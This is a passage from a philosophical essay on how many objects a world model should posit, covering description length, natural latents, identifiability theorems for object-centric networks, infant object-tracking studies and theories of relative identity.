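The earlier odds for the ball scene, with its ten colours and 95% chance of a matching reading, can be converted into bits. When a red ball goes in and a red ball comes out, describing the second colour takes −log₂ 0.95, or 0.07 bits, if it is the same ball, and log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, if it is a different one. The difference of 3.25 bits is the base-2 logarithm of the earlier factor of 9.5. If a green ball comes out instead, describing its colour takes 7.49 bits if there is only one ball, because the reading must then be an unlikely error, but still 3.32 bits if there are two, so adding an object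 shortens this description by 4.17 bits. Stating that there is a second ball also takes some code, and one bit for this would correspond to prior odds of 2 to 1 in favour of one ball.

A ball that nobody ever sees lengthens a model's description only if no rule already implies it. In that case, the code that mentions the ball shortens nothing else, so the shortest model leaves it out. But suppose a machine has put a ball behind each of a hundred screens, and an observer has looked behind 99 of them. The short rule "one ball behind every screen" covers the last ball too. A model without that ball has one object fewer but a longer description, because it needs an exception, and identifying the exempt screen alone takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

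Claims that something stays the same over time can also shorten a description. Yudkowsky imagines a friend who wins ten lotteries in a row. With a million tickets in each lottery, naming one winner takes about 20 bits, so naming ten takes about 200. Stating that the same person wins every time and naming that person once takes about 20 bits, plus a short rule. A model of a video can save bits in the same way by storing a ball's colour once instead of in every frame. Over a hundred frames with perfect colour readings, this takes 3.3 bits instead of 332.

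### Two lamps and one rule

More objects can even make the model itself shorter. Two lamps, for example, might each have eight brightness levels. Every second, each lamp may change its level, with probabilities that depend only on its current level. The two lamps follow the same rule and don't affect each other.

A model that treats the two lamps as one object has 8 × 8 = 64 possible states, so it needs a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 probabilities to predict the next state. A model that treats them as two objects with a shared rule needs only 8 × 8 = 64 probabilities, one for each combination of a lamp's current and next level. It multiplies these to get the probability of any joint change. For example, if a lamp at level 3 moves to level 4 half the time, and a lamp at level 6 moves to level 5 a fifth of the time, both changes happen together a tenth of the time.

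At eight bits per entry, the large table takes 32,768 bits and the small one takes 512, plus a short piece of code to apply it to each lamp separately. The starting state takes six bits whether it is recorded as one of 64 states or as two levels at three bits each. With a third lamp, the large table would grow to 512 × 512, or 262,144 entries. The small table would still have 64, and the new lamp would add only three bits for its starting level and whatever bits are needed to change "two lamps" to "three".

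A model could also describe the pair of lamps as one object with two independent parts. It would use the same table of 64 entries, apply it to each part and multiply the results, so its program could be identical to that of a model with two objects. The saving therefore comes from factoring the state (splitting it into quantities that change independently) and reusing one rule for both, rather than from positing more objects.

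Counting one object for every independent factor doesn't repair the argument either. If a single ball slides without friction in a square tray and bounces off the sides, its motion from left to right doesn't affect its motion from front to back, and both follow the same rule. A model that treats the two motions as separate factors gets the same kind of saving as with the lamps, even though there is only one ball. A short description can reveal which quantities belong together and which rules recur, but we need a further principle to determine which of these groupings are objects.

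### Dependence on the language

A common complaint is that code length depends on the language the code is written in. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Decoherence is Simple* claims that, for any two hypotheses, one can make either the simpler one by choosing a suitable representation. A language with a built-in command for "rolling ball" favours models with balls, while one built for pixel grids favours models without them.

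The standard answer in the theory of program length is that one can translate between languages. An interpreter is a program in one language that runs programs written in another, so changing the language alters the length of the shortest program by at most the length of an interpreter. That length doesn't depend on the amount of data, so with enough data the difference becomes negligible.

That reply works better for the lamps than for the ball. Suppose the 64 joint states arrive with arbitrary numbers from 1 to 64, so that nothing in the data shows that each stands for a pair of levels. Listing which pair each number stands for takes about 296 bits, far less than the 32,256 bits saved by the smaller table. But the choice between one ball and two depended on only about four bits, and an interpreter can easily take thousands. When a scene provides few observations, the choice of language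 can therefore determine how many objects the shortest description contains.

### The cost of keeping track

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for ignoring a program's memory and running time. First, memory and running time don't have to share a fixed amount of probability, as alternative programs do. Second, penalising large universes has a poor record. People once objected to the idea that nebulae were distant galaxies because it seemed to imply an unreasonable number of stars, and they were wrong.

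These reasons concern what to believe, but a robot also has to decide what to represent, and each object it tracks takes memory and computation at every step. If eight similar balls disappear behind a screen and eight come out, there are 40,320 ways to match them up. Leonid Levin, another founder of the theory, proposed accounting for time by adding the logarithm of a program's running time to its description length. Doubling the running time then adds only one bit, and even taking a step for each atom in a gram of hydrogen adds only about 79 bits. A robot could not run a program that long at all, so its computation is limited by a fixed budget rather than a small penalty.

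A system with limited resources has a reason to track few objects, but its limits are not evidence of how many objects exist. A robot can be confident that a crowd contains hundreds of people and still track only the four in its path. Ignoring the others makes its predictions less accurate only if they affect what it needs to predict.

The same limits mean that no real system computes the ideal measure. The LessWrong commenter points out that it can't be computed in any reasonable time, and there is no general way to confirm that a search has found the shortest program. A learning system can at best find the shortest of the models it has tried.

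### Short programs without objects

A more basic problem is that the shortest program may not contain anything we would recognise as an object. *Law without law* (2017) is an extreme example. It assumes no world or physical laws, only the states of an observer and the postulate that Solomonoff's method correctly predicts what comes next. It then derives that things will look to the observer as if there were a world with simple, probabilistic laws. If even the world has to be derived, the parts of a short program need not correspond to balls or lamps.

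More ordinary programs raise the same difficulty. A program that updates every point of a grid according to its neighbours could reproduce a rolling ball perfectly without any variable for the ball. One reply is to look for objects in the patterns the program produces instead of in its code, as Daniel Dennett does when he ties the reality of a pattern to the compression it allows. Another reply is that computing power is limited. Updating a million grid points takes much more work than updating one ball's position and speed, so a system that can't do that much work has a reason to use the ball, even if the grid program is shorter. Limited computing power is therefore a reason both to include objects in the model and to keep their number small.

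### Do language models prefer simpler hypotheses?

The arguments above concern what a system should prefer. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested what language models actually do when several hypotheses explain the same facts. They generated small worlds in which invented categories formed a tree, as cats come under mammals, and each category had properties and named members. They then hid some of the facts, gave the model observations that followed from the hidden facts, and asked for hypotheses to explain those observations. They invented the categories so that the models could not rely on what they knew about real animals.

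An answer was weakly correct if it explained every observation, and strongly correct if it matched the hidden facts, which were the simplest explanation. Sun and Saparov also scored quality by how much work the average hypothesis did:

quality = (average uses per proposed hypothesis) / (average uses per true hypothesis).

A hypothesis is "used" each time it appears in a proof of an observation. An answer that fails to explain every observation scores zero. In their example, three true hypotheses are each used three times, for an average of 3. A wordier answer replaces one of them, "All rodents are mammals", with separate claims about rats and squirrels, and adds a needless claim that cats are hairy. Its five hypotheses have ten uses, for an average of 2, so its quality is 2/3.

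All the models were more than 80% accurate on both measures when there was one fact to find and a single layer of categories. When there were several facts to find, adding a second layer lowered accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of true hypotheses rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. In trees with four layers, every model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but rarely gave the simplest explanation. Newer reasoning models, including o3 and GPT-5.4 in a revised version of the study, did better than Llama 3 70B, but they too found valid explanations more often than the simplest ones.

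That gap is better evidence about parsimony than the overall fall in accuracy, which could reflect ordinary errors of reasoning. The mistakes included some related to simplicity, such as repeating an observation as its own explanation, and some unrelated to it, such as concluding that all mammals are cats when the hidden fact was that all cats are mammals. Fine-tuning raised the strong accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 11 percentage points with one layer but only 1.5 with four.

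The test counts hypotheses, not objects. The problems name the individuals, so a model can't improve its score by positing fewer of them. The score doesn't measure description length either, because a general rule about mammals and a fact about one animal each count as one hypothesis. A language model could get a perfect score and still be equally likely to posit one ball or two behind the screen.

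## The case that objects are fixed by structure in the world

If the shortest program for a scene need not contain any objects, perhaps we should look for them in the scene itself. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, asks why a water bottle seems like a natural object when its left half does not. One answer is that lifting the left half also lifts the right half, whether or not anyone has a concept of a bottle.

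Wentworth distinguishes three possible grounds for preferring one division of the world to another. First, an agent may want concepts that other agents can express in terms of their own. Second, the structure of the environment may make some concepts more useful than others. In a gas, small errors in what we know about the molecules grow so fast that soon only a few summary quantities, such as temperature and pressure, help any observer make predictions. Third, the structure of minds may lead them to the same concepts. Most networks that do well at a given task might pass information between their parts in much the same way, so different training runs would produce the same internal variables, though Wentworth allows that this may be false. Ideally, all three grounds would lead to the same division.

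Only the structure of the environment directly supports the claim that objects are in the world. Two agents could translate each other's concepts perfectly just because they share a bias, and networks could resemble each other just because engineers built them alike.

### Bodies and patterns

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposed three criteria for the physical bodies that infants single out. A body is cohesive, so its parts stay connected as it moves. It is bounded, so it stays distinct from whatever it touches, and it moves on a continuous path. A bottle on a table meets all three criteria. Its left half is cohesive and moves continuously, but it isn't bounded, because nothing separates it from the right half. The criteria suit solid things best. A cloud or a flock of starlings fails at least one, although a model may have good reason to represent such things.

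Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a test that clouds and flocks can pass. For Dennett, a pattern in some data is real if the data have a description shorter than a point-by-point list, even if nobody has found that description. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off depending on the state of their neighbours. A "glider" is a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. No cell moves, but anyone who has noticed the glider can work out that it will be 100 cells away in 400 steps, without updating the grid. The glider is therefore a real pattern, even if the program that runs the grid contains no reference to it.

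A short description alone doesn't exclude the left half of a bottle, which is about as easy to describe as the whole. Petersen, in *Toward an Algorithmic Metaphysics* (2013), adds conditions that are meant to exclude it. He imagines a world made of a ring of cells, each black or white. A stretch of cells is a composite object if it meets three conditions:

1. Some program prints the stretch and is shorter than a program that lists its cells.
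2. No way of cutting the stretch into pieces allows separate programs to print them for the same number of bits or fewer in total.
3. No longer stretch that contains it has an equally short or shorter program.

Suppose 10,000 black cells lie next to a stretch of cells that spells out the digits of π. The two stretches together are compressible, but they fail the second condition because describing them together is no shorter than describing each separately. A desk plus the Eiffel Tower would fail for the same reason. The left half of the black stretch fails the third condition, because a program that prints 5,000 black cells can print all 10,000 if we change one number in it.

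Petersen admits a flaw in this. Writing 10,000 in binary takes 14 digits and writing 5,000 takes 13, so the program for the bottle's left half is slightly shorter, and strictly the half counts as an object. He suggests ignoring differences of about that size, but concedes that this fix is clumsy. Whether the half counts as an object therefore depends on a difference of about one bit and on how large a difference someone chooses to ignore.

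### A variable that every part reveals

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) approach the question through translation. They define a natural latent as a latent variable Λ that meets two conditions with respect to some observed parts of the world, such as X₁ and X₂. The first is mediation, which means that once we know Λ, learning about one part gives us no further information about the others.

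P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second condition is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to recover Λ.

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in any sizeable region, and once we know the temperature, the exact state of the molecules in one region gives us almost no further information about those in a distant one.

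A rigid bottle works in a similar way. Suppose it stands at one of 16 equally likely places on a shelf, and one camera sees only its left half while another sees only its right. Each image also shows scratches, which are unrelated between the two halves. Either image reveals the bottle's place, and once we know the place, the left image doesn't help us predict the right one. So the place is a natural latent. Specifying it takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, which is all the information the two images share. A scratch on the left isn't a natural latent, because the right image doesn't reveal it. If the bottle could also be red or green all over, its place alone would no longer mediate between the images, since red on the left would predict red on the right. The natural latent would then be place and colour together.

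The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models may have different latent variables. It assumes that they divide their observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, that they give the same probabilities to everything they might observe, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice is then guaranteed to be able to calculate her latent from Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

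In the bottle example, Bob's latent must contain whatever the two images have in common, or else each image would still help predict the other once he knew the latent. They have the place in common, so his latent must contain the place. For the other direction of the proof, Bob can use the whole left image as his latent, because once he knows that image, it gives him no further information about the right one. He could equally use the right image. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so either image alone must be enough to work out her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

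The result also holds approximately when there are small errors. Suppose each image points to the wrong place 1% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other 15 places. Someone who has seen one image then has about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the place. By Wentworth and Lorell's bound, anyone who knows Bob's latent has at most twice that uncertainty, or about 0.24 bits out of a possible 4.

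Wentworth and Lorell also show that a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, since every other such variable contains at least the same information. This is a form of parsimony, but it limits information, not the number of objects. A model with two half-bottles, each with its own record of its place, contains the same 4 bits as a model with one bottle, because the two records always match, so the two models are equivalent under the theorem. The place is also a natural latent for the two quarters that make up the left half, just as it is for the two halves of the whole bottle. To pick out the bottle rather than its left half, one has to add a rule, like Petersen's third condition, that an object includes every part that reveals the same variable. Under that rule, a hand carrying the bottle is also part of the object, at least until it lets go.

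### Proofs that a network can recover the objects

Another body of theory starts from the process that produces an image. Suppose a scene contains K objects, each with its own group of numbers for properties such as position, size and colour, and an unknown process f turns these numbers into pixels. A learner sees only the images. Identifiability theorems give the conditions under which the learner can recover the hidden numbers, and what remains ambiguous. Without assumptions about f or how the numbers vary, the learner can't recover them, because many sets of hidden numbers would produce the same images.

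Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, gave what they believe to be the first such result for objects. They make two main assumptions about f. Compositionality means that each pixel depends on the numbers of at most one object. Irreducibility means that no object's pixels fall into two sets that vary independently. To make this precise, they use the rank of a matrix J that records how each pixel responds to small changes in the object's numbers. The rank is the number of independent ways in which the pixels can change. For every division of an object's pixels into sets S₁ and S₂, irreducibility requires

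rank(J for S₁ and S₂ together) < rank(J for S₁) + rank(J for S₂).

If a bottle can only slide along a shelf, the pixels of its left half can change in only one way, and so can those of its right half. The two halves together can also change in only one way. Since 1 is less than 1 + 1, this split doesn't divide the bottle into two objects. Two balls that roll separately can change in two ways together, and 2 is not less than 1 + 1, so they can't count as one object. The condition doesn't depend on how often things appear together. Seeing a coffee cup makes a table more likely, but moving the cup doesn't move the table. Brady and colleagues relate irreducibility to Spelke's idea that the parts of an object move together.

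The theorem covers networks that turn an image into groups of numbers without losing information, and whose reverse mapping from numbers to pixels is also compositional. If f has both properties, each of the network's groups captures exactly one object. The theorem does not determine the order of the groups or how each group encodes its object. For example, a network might store the sum and difference of a ball's position and size instead of the two values themselves.

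The proof also requires the network to have exactly as many numbers available as it takes to describe the scene. A network with no spare room can't store all the information about parts of two objects in one group and still reconstruct the whole scene. If it spreads that information over several groups, some pixel will depend on more than one of them. The proof no longer works when the network has spare room, and Brady and colleagues found signs that such networks put information about several objects into one group. So even this account of objects relies on a limit on how many numbers a network can store, though not directly on how many objects it posits.

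### Objects that affect each other

In real scenes, a pixel can depend on more than one object, as happens with reflections, translucent surfaces and edges where one object hides another. Instead of assuming that each pixel depends on only one object, *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) assumes that the image is a sum of contributions, one from each object. It shows that a model of this form can produce reasonable images of combinations absent from its training data. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, prove that certain autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then rebuild it) learn representations of objects that remain correct in new combinations.

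*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) unifies these results under the principle that the parts of one thing interact in more complex ways than separate things do. A car can move without changing the street around it, but moving only its front half would break the car. The paper defines levels of interaction. At level 0, no pixel depends on both objects. At level 1, two objects may affect the same pixel, but a change in one doesn't alter the effect of a change in the other. At level 2, a change in one may alter the effect of a change in the other, but no further variable can alter how much. For each of these levels, the paper proves that a network can recover the objects if they interact at no more than that level and no object can be split into parts that also interact at no more than that level. The proof needs further technical conditions, such as that the pattern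 survives when one re-expresses an object's numbers in another basis. The two earlier sets of assumptions are special cases at levels 0 and 1.

The latest of these results still assumes this kind of process. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) ask what a network needs to recognise a penguin in a desert after seeing penguins only in snow. Engineers can build the required structure directly into a network that learns to generate images from objects and then reverses that process. If the network instead goes straight from images to objects, the required structure depends on the geometry of images it has never seen, so engineers generally can't impose it. When the researchers trained both types from scratch on photorealistic synthetic images, the networks that went straight from images to objects usually did poorly on new combinations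 and needed large-scale pretraining to improve.

Recent proofs guarantee less about objects for networks that learn by prediction. JEPAs, one family of such networks, predict an internal representation of one observation from that of a related observation, without reconstructing pixels. According to *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), one version recovers the hidden variables of a world up to a rotation if and only if those variables follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. But a rotation can mix objects. If two balls have positions a and b, the network may represent (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A linear probe could then recover both positions perfectly, even though neither of the network's variables describes a single ball.

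*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) notes that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee recovery of the underlying states in general, and uses information about actions to recover variables one by one. *DSReg* (2026) also aims to recover each variable separately, up to order and sign. That would separate a from b, but it wouldn't bind each ball's colour to its position.

### More than one correct division

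All these theorems are conditional. Brady's group proves that a network can find the objects if the world produces images from separate objects, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents already make the same predictions. Someone who doubts that the world comes divided into objects can therefore accept every proof. A defender can reply that researchers can check whether a given scene meets the assumptions, and that some scenes with reflections don't. Wentworth and Lorell's agents also need to agree only about the two parts in question, and the conditions on their latents need hold only approximately. These replies are fair, but they limit the claim to places where the world has this structure. There, the structure determines what a good model will contain. Natural latents don't always exist, and an exact one exists only if some quantity can be read perfectly from each part.

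Whether a variable is a natural latent also depends on the choice of parts. Estimating a gas's temperature from ten of its molecules gives a typical error of about 26%, while using a million gives an error of about 0.1%. Temperature is therefore a natural latent for large regions of the gas but not for tiny ones. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell note that their guarantee for 1,000 rolls of a biased die is much tighter if one treats the rolls as two batches of 500 than as 1,000 separate parts.

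A harder problem is that the same scene can satisfy the conditions in more than one way. For example, two lamps might each light their own patch of wall, with a strip between them where their light adds up. Under the 2023 assumptions, no pixel may depend on two objects, so the lamps can't be separate objects. They count as one, because however the wall's pixels are divided into two sets, the sets share information. At level 1 of the later theory, separate objects may add their light in the same pixel, so the lamps can count as two, provided that each lamp's brightness responds to its own dial in a suitably non-linear way. The number of objects on the same wall therefore depends on how much interaction the theory allows between them, and Brady and colleagues acknowledge that the right level is generally unknown in practice.

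The best reply is that both answers describe real structure at different scales. Petersen accepts a similar result in his world of cells. If a run of 5,000 black cells followed by 3,000 white ones occurs six times in a row, each stripe is an object and so is the whole pattern, but a pair of neighbouring stripes is not. His definition also lets two objects share some cells, as two streets share the crossing where they meet. On this view, the world still excludes most possible divisions, including the one that prompted Wentworth's question, but it does not by itself supply a single number of objects for a model to match.

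### Whether networks agree because of the world

Wentworth and Lorell also cite evidence that different minds end up with similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings beforehand. Engineers can sometimes merge separately trained networks into one that works. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) goes further, claiming that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

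Critics attribute this agreement to similar networks learning from similar data. The photographs and text were made by people, at a human scale, about things people found worth recording, so the networks would agree whether or not their categories existed in the world. There is also much less evidence that networks agree about objects such as dogs or trees than about simple features. Many image networks develop detectors for edges and curves, but any efficient code for images would be expected to include these.

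Defenders can answer that the training data are becoming more varied. Medical scans and satellite images have little in common with holiday photographs, so agreement across all of them would be harder to attribute to one source. Critics reply that people also designed these instruments and chose where to point them. That is true, but if a network trained without captions or labels groups the pixels of a whole bottle, the fact that a person took the photograph does little to explain why it didn't group only the left half, which is also in the picture. Photographers' habit of framing whole bottles might still be part of the explanation.

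Artificial data allow a cleaner test, because researchers know the hidden groups and those groups needn't match any human category. Brady and colleagues trained 180 networks on data generated from two, three or five groups of numbers. Networks that reconstructed the data well and kept the influence of each group separate recovered the true groups, while others did worse. This is better evidence that structure in the data can determine the grouping than any similarity between networks trained on internet data. But the researchers built the data to have the structure their theorem requires, so the experiment can't show how much of the real world has that structure.

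### The same bottle a minute later

None of these conditions yet determines whether a bottle seen later is the same bottle. Petersen leaves persistence to future work. Brady and colleagues' theorems treat each image separately and leave the order of the groups arbitrary. In their tests on images, they had to match groups to objects afresh for every image, so the result doesn't link the group that represents a ball in one frame to the group that represents it in the next.

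Wentworth and Lorell do give an example that extends over time. If one part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same for a long period while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed up, the part that stays the same is approximately a natural latent between the earlier state and the later one. The colour of a ball could play this role before and after it passes behind a screen. But suppose a factory picks one colour at random for each box of balls. Each ball then reveals the colour of its box, and if two balls from the same box have nothing else in common, that colour is a natural latent between them too. One ball seen twice and two balls seen once each meet the conditions equally well, so the conditions don't establish persistence, which requires numerical identity and not just similarity.

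Comparing how an object interacts with its surroundings at the two times has the same problem, because a second ball from the same mould would interact with them in the same way. Spelke's criterion of continuous motion handles this better, because even two balls that are exactly alike can't follow the same path at the same time. On this view, whether the red ball that comes out from behind the screen is the one that went in depends on what happened to its matter there. The answer is settled even though an observer who can't see behind the screen is uncertain about it.

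That is convincing for balls, which keep their matter and their shape. It is less convincing for a glass bottle that someone melts down and blows into a vase. Like the car in the crusher, the bottle follows an unbroken path but stops being the kind of thing it was. A model that tracks the glass and a model that tracks the bottle can record the same path for every piece of matter but give different answers about whether the object survived.

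## The case that identity depends on the model or the kind

The vase is the same glass as the melted bottle but not the same bottle, so to say whether they are the same thing, we have to ask "the same what?" Several philosophers have concluded from such cases that sameness depends on more than the object, for instance on the kind of thing we have in mind or the theory we are using. They mean quite different things by this, and while some of their claims give a model a rule for reducing its number of objects, others imply that there is no single number to reduce.

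### The same book in two copies

Peter Geach, who introduced the idea of relative identity in the 1960s, started his argument from counting. Gottlob Frege had pointed out that a number needs a noun, as in the example of the pack of cards. Geach thought "the same" needs a noun too. According to Perry's *Relative Identity and Number* (1978), Geach claimed that Frege's insight should have led Frege to relative identity. Alston and Bennett's *Identity and Cardinality* (1984) quotes Geach as calling the need for a noun "a truism". Both papers reject Geach's argument.

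Geach's distinctive further claim is that x and y can be the same F but different Gs, where F and G are kinds of thing and both x and y are Gs. The last condition excludes cases like a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes. They are the same animal but not different caterpillars, because the butterfly isn't a caterpillar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) gives an example that meets the condition. Two copies of one novel are the same book but different copies.

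This conflicts with Leibniz's law, which holds that if x and y are identical, whatever is true of x is true of y. The conflict takes five steps:

1. A is the same book as B.
2. A and B are both copies, but A is not the same copy as B.
3. If A is the same book as B, then whatever is true of A is true of B. (This applies Leibniz's law to "the same book".)
4. A is the same copy as A.
5. Step 4 says something true of A, namely that A is the same copy as it. By steps 1 and 3, this must be true of B as well, so A is the same copy as B. That contradicts step 2.

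Geach rejects step 3. On his view, being the same book guarantees that A and B share some properties, such as their plot, but not all, so one copy can have a coffee stain that the other lacks. Mathematicians use relations of this sort. Two whole numbers are congruent modulo 3 if their difference is a multiple of 3, so 2 and 11 are congruent. Adding 4 to each gives 6 and 15, which are also congruent, but 2 is even and 11 is odd.

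It is hard to say which properties each kind of sameness preserves. Geach can't abandon Leibniz's law entirely, because if x and y are the same dog and x is a Dalmatian, y must be one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there has been little systematic work on this. As a partial defence, it points out that "the same shape" raises the same question, and nobody thinks shapes are incoherent for that reason. But this defence invites the objection that Geach is describing similarity instead of identity, and one of his own examples seems to strengthen it. He defined a "surman" as a man, and counted two men as the same surman if they share a surname, so two different men can be the same surman merely by having the same surname.

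Another objection is that relative identity depends on ordinary identity. Geach suggested treating 1/2 and 2/4 as different fractions that are the same rational number. Fractions x/y and u/v are the same rational number if xv = yu, and here 1 × 4 = 2 × 2. The equals sign in that rule stands for ordinary identity between whole numbers. A defender can reply that some kinds of sameness are basic and need no such rule, but the example doesn't support that claim.

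Perry keeps Leibniz's law by saying that "A" and "B" change their reference halfway through the sentence. In "A is the same book as B" they refer to a book, and in "A and B are different copies" they refer to copies. This adds an object, since the shelf now holds two copies and also one book. On Geach's view it holds only the two copies, which count as one book. Relative identity is therefore more parsimonious in this case, but how much that matters depends on how we measure simplicity. If we measure description length, a short rule that copies with the same text belong to one book adds very few bits, and saving them does not seem a good enough reason to abandon Leibniz's law.

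Two standard answers reconcile the law with change over time, which might seem a stronger reason to abandon it. The ball that went behind the screen was on the left and the ball that came out was on the right, so they appear to differ in a property. One answer is that properties hold at times, so a single ball can be on the left at one moment and on the right at another. The other is that the ball is extended in time and has different stages, just as it has different halves. A model that treats the ball as the same still has to carry over its colour and update its position. The standard view puts that information into laws about how balls behave, while Geach's view would put it into the meaning of "the same ball".

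In *The Strong Theory of Relative Identity*, Molto (2014) finds that none of the arguments for Geach's theory are conclusive and none of the arguments against it succeed. This seems a fair verdict on the theory's consistency, but consistency alone is not enough reason to accept a theory that rejects such a useful law.

### Kinds without relativity

David Wiggins agrees with Geach that the question "the same what?" always has an answer, but he denies that different answers can conflict. In *Sameness and Substance Renewed*, he gives Leibniz's law a status like that of the law of non-contradiction. If the law holds for every kind of sameness and x is the same F as y, then x has every property y has. If y is a G, one of those properties is being the same G as y, so x is also the same G as y. Therefore, if a model correctly identifies the later ball with the earlier one under one kind, they cannot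 be two different things under another.

For Wiggins, to single something out is to draw its boundaries in space and time and distinguish it from other things. A thinker can do this only by treating it as a thing of some kind, which helps to settle what would count as the same thing later. The thinker need not be able to put this into words, but can't choose freely how to do it, because what it takes to single out a thing depends on what that thing is. Persistence through change, he writes, "is not make-believe". Someone who tracks a caterpillar only as a caterpillar will wrongly think it has gone when the butterfly appears, because the term "caterpillar" covers only part of the animal's life.

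Wiggins's view therefore doesn't allow a model to reduce its number of objects by switching to a more convenient kind. But it implies that a model needs information about kinds to get the number right, since a rule that works for balls will fail for caterpillars. Wiggins doesn't claim to define identity in simpler terms, or to have refuted Geach outright. He thinks the dispute can be settled only by comparing fully developed accounts of how people pick things out and keep track of them.

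### When infants begin to use kinds

Xu and Carey's experiments with infants bear on how people come to do this. In the experiment with the rabbit and the cup, twelve-month-olds inferred from the difference between the toys that there were two objects, but ten-month-olds did not. In another condition, the infants first saw both toys at once, one on each side. Ten-month-olds then did look longer when removing the screen revealed only one toy. They could evidently keep two objects in mind, but they told them apart by position rather than by the difference between the toys.

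Xu and Carey concluded that infants begin with the general kind "bounded physical object" and acquire narrower kinds, such as "cup", towards the end of their first year. Words may help, since ten-month-olds did better with familiar objects if their parents reported that they understood the names. Fei Xu later found that nine-month-olds could succeed if an adult called the toys by two different names as they appeared, but not if the adult used one name for both.

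Teresa Wilcox and Renée Baillargeon challenged the timetable in 1998 with a simpler task. A box went behind a screen and a ball came out, and the screen was either wide enough to hide both or too narrow. Infants of seven and a half months looked longer when the screen was narrow, as if they had worked out that the two objects could not both fit behind it. On their account, the ten-month-olds in the original experiment noticed the difference between the toys but had trouble comparing what they had seen with the display that followed.

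Success on the simpler task doesn't require kinds, however, because a box and a ball also differ in shape. In 2004, Xu, Carey and Quint tested twelve-month-olds with differences within a kind. The infants treated a cup and a bottle as two objects, but not two cups that differed in colour or size. This suggests that kinds matter more than features at that age, at least in this task. Hildebrandt and colleagues would still ask whether the infants expected two objects or only a certain pattern of features. Even if infants do count by kinds, the result wouldn't decide between Geach and Wiggins, who agree that people use kinds but disagree about what follows from it.

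### Merging what a theory cannot tell apart

W. V. O. Quine connects sameness to theories instead of kinds. In "Identity, Ostension, and Hypostasis", an essay in *From a Logical Point of View*, he starts with Heraclitus's claim that nobody can bathe in the same river twice, because the water is always new. Quine replies that a person can bathe in the same river twice, but not in the same river stage, which is a momentary part of the river.

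A river has one stage, a, and another stage two days later, b. By then the water that made up a has scattered, with half of it out at sea, and this scattered water is c. The stages a and b belong to the same river, and a and c belong to the same water. If someone points first to a and then to b and says that both are the same thing, this shows that the speaker was talking about the river, not the stages or the water. The two stages are still distinct.

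The same applies to a red ball before and after it passes behind a screen. When we say "it is the same ball", we are talking about balls that last through time instead of momentary red patches. But even after we have decided to talk about lasting balls, it remains a question of fact whether the later patch is a stage of the same ball as the earlier one or of a second ball that was waiting behind the screen.

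Quine then proposes a general rule, which he calls the identification of indiscernibles. If a theory's terms can't distinguish certain objects, we should reinterpret the theory so that those objects are one. His example is a theory in which whatever applies to one person applies to everyone with the same income. The theory is simpler if we take it to be about income groups instead of people.

Suppose that Ann and Bob earn £20,000, Carl and Dina earn £30,000, and Eve and Fay earn £40,000. A theory with terms only for income has no sentence that is true of Ann and false of Bob. To apply the rule, we put people into the same class if no sentence of the theory distinguishes them, then replace each class with one object that has its members' income. This turns the six people into three objects. Logicians call the result a quotient structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the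 same sentences are true before and after the merger, provided that "the same" meant "indistinguishable in this theory" from the start.

Now add "is married to" to the theory, and suppose that Ann is married to Carl and nobody else is married. Ann differs from Bob because she has a spouse, and Carl differs from Dina for the same reason. Eve and Fay remain indistinguishable. The theory now has five objects instead of three, although nothing about the people has changed.

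| What the theory can express | Objects after merging |
|---|---|
| Income only | Ann and Bob; Carl and Dina; Eve and Fay (3) |
| Income and marriage | Ann; Bob; Carl; Dina; Eve and Fay (5) |

The vocabulary also limits how many objects there can be. A theory with one yes-or-no property and no relations can have at most two, because any three things must include two that match on that property and so count as the same object. With ten such properties, the limit is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

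This is a real rule of parsimony, and unlike a preference for fewer objects, it specifies exactly when to merge. But Quine points out that the reduction is only local. One river replaces many river stages in a discussion where we never need to distinguish the stages. Our total view of the world still includes them, along with the river we have added. A world model that stores a red patch for every frame and also a record for the ball has more entries than one that stores only the patches. It becomes smaller only if it can discard the patches or compute them from the ball's record.

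Merging can also discard information a model needs. We can't tell from the three income groups how many people earn £20,000. In the urn experiments by Kemp and colleagues, a theory that distinguished balls only by colour would have at most two objects, white and grey, however many balls were in the urn. This loss matters because the experiment was about how many balls there were and how likely the next one was to be new. Quine himself says his rule is vague wherever the boundary between one discussion and another is vague. It applies most cleanly to a closed subject with a fixed vocabulary, whereas a robot can seldom predict which distinctions it will need.

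Merging objects can also leave a model with abstract objects rather than fewer bodies. Quine draws a figure with 33 regions that have only five different shapes, so a theory that can describe only shape should have five objects. We can treat an income group as a scattered physical thing made up of all its members, but we can't treat the five shapes this way. The triangles together fill the whole figure, and so do the squares, so the triangle and the square would be the same object. The five shapes therefore have to be abstract.

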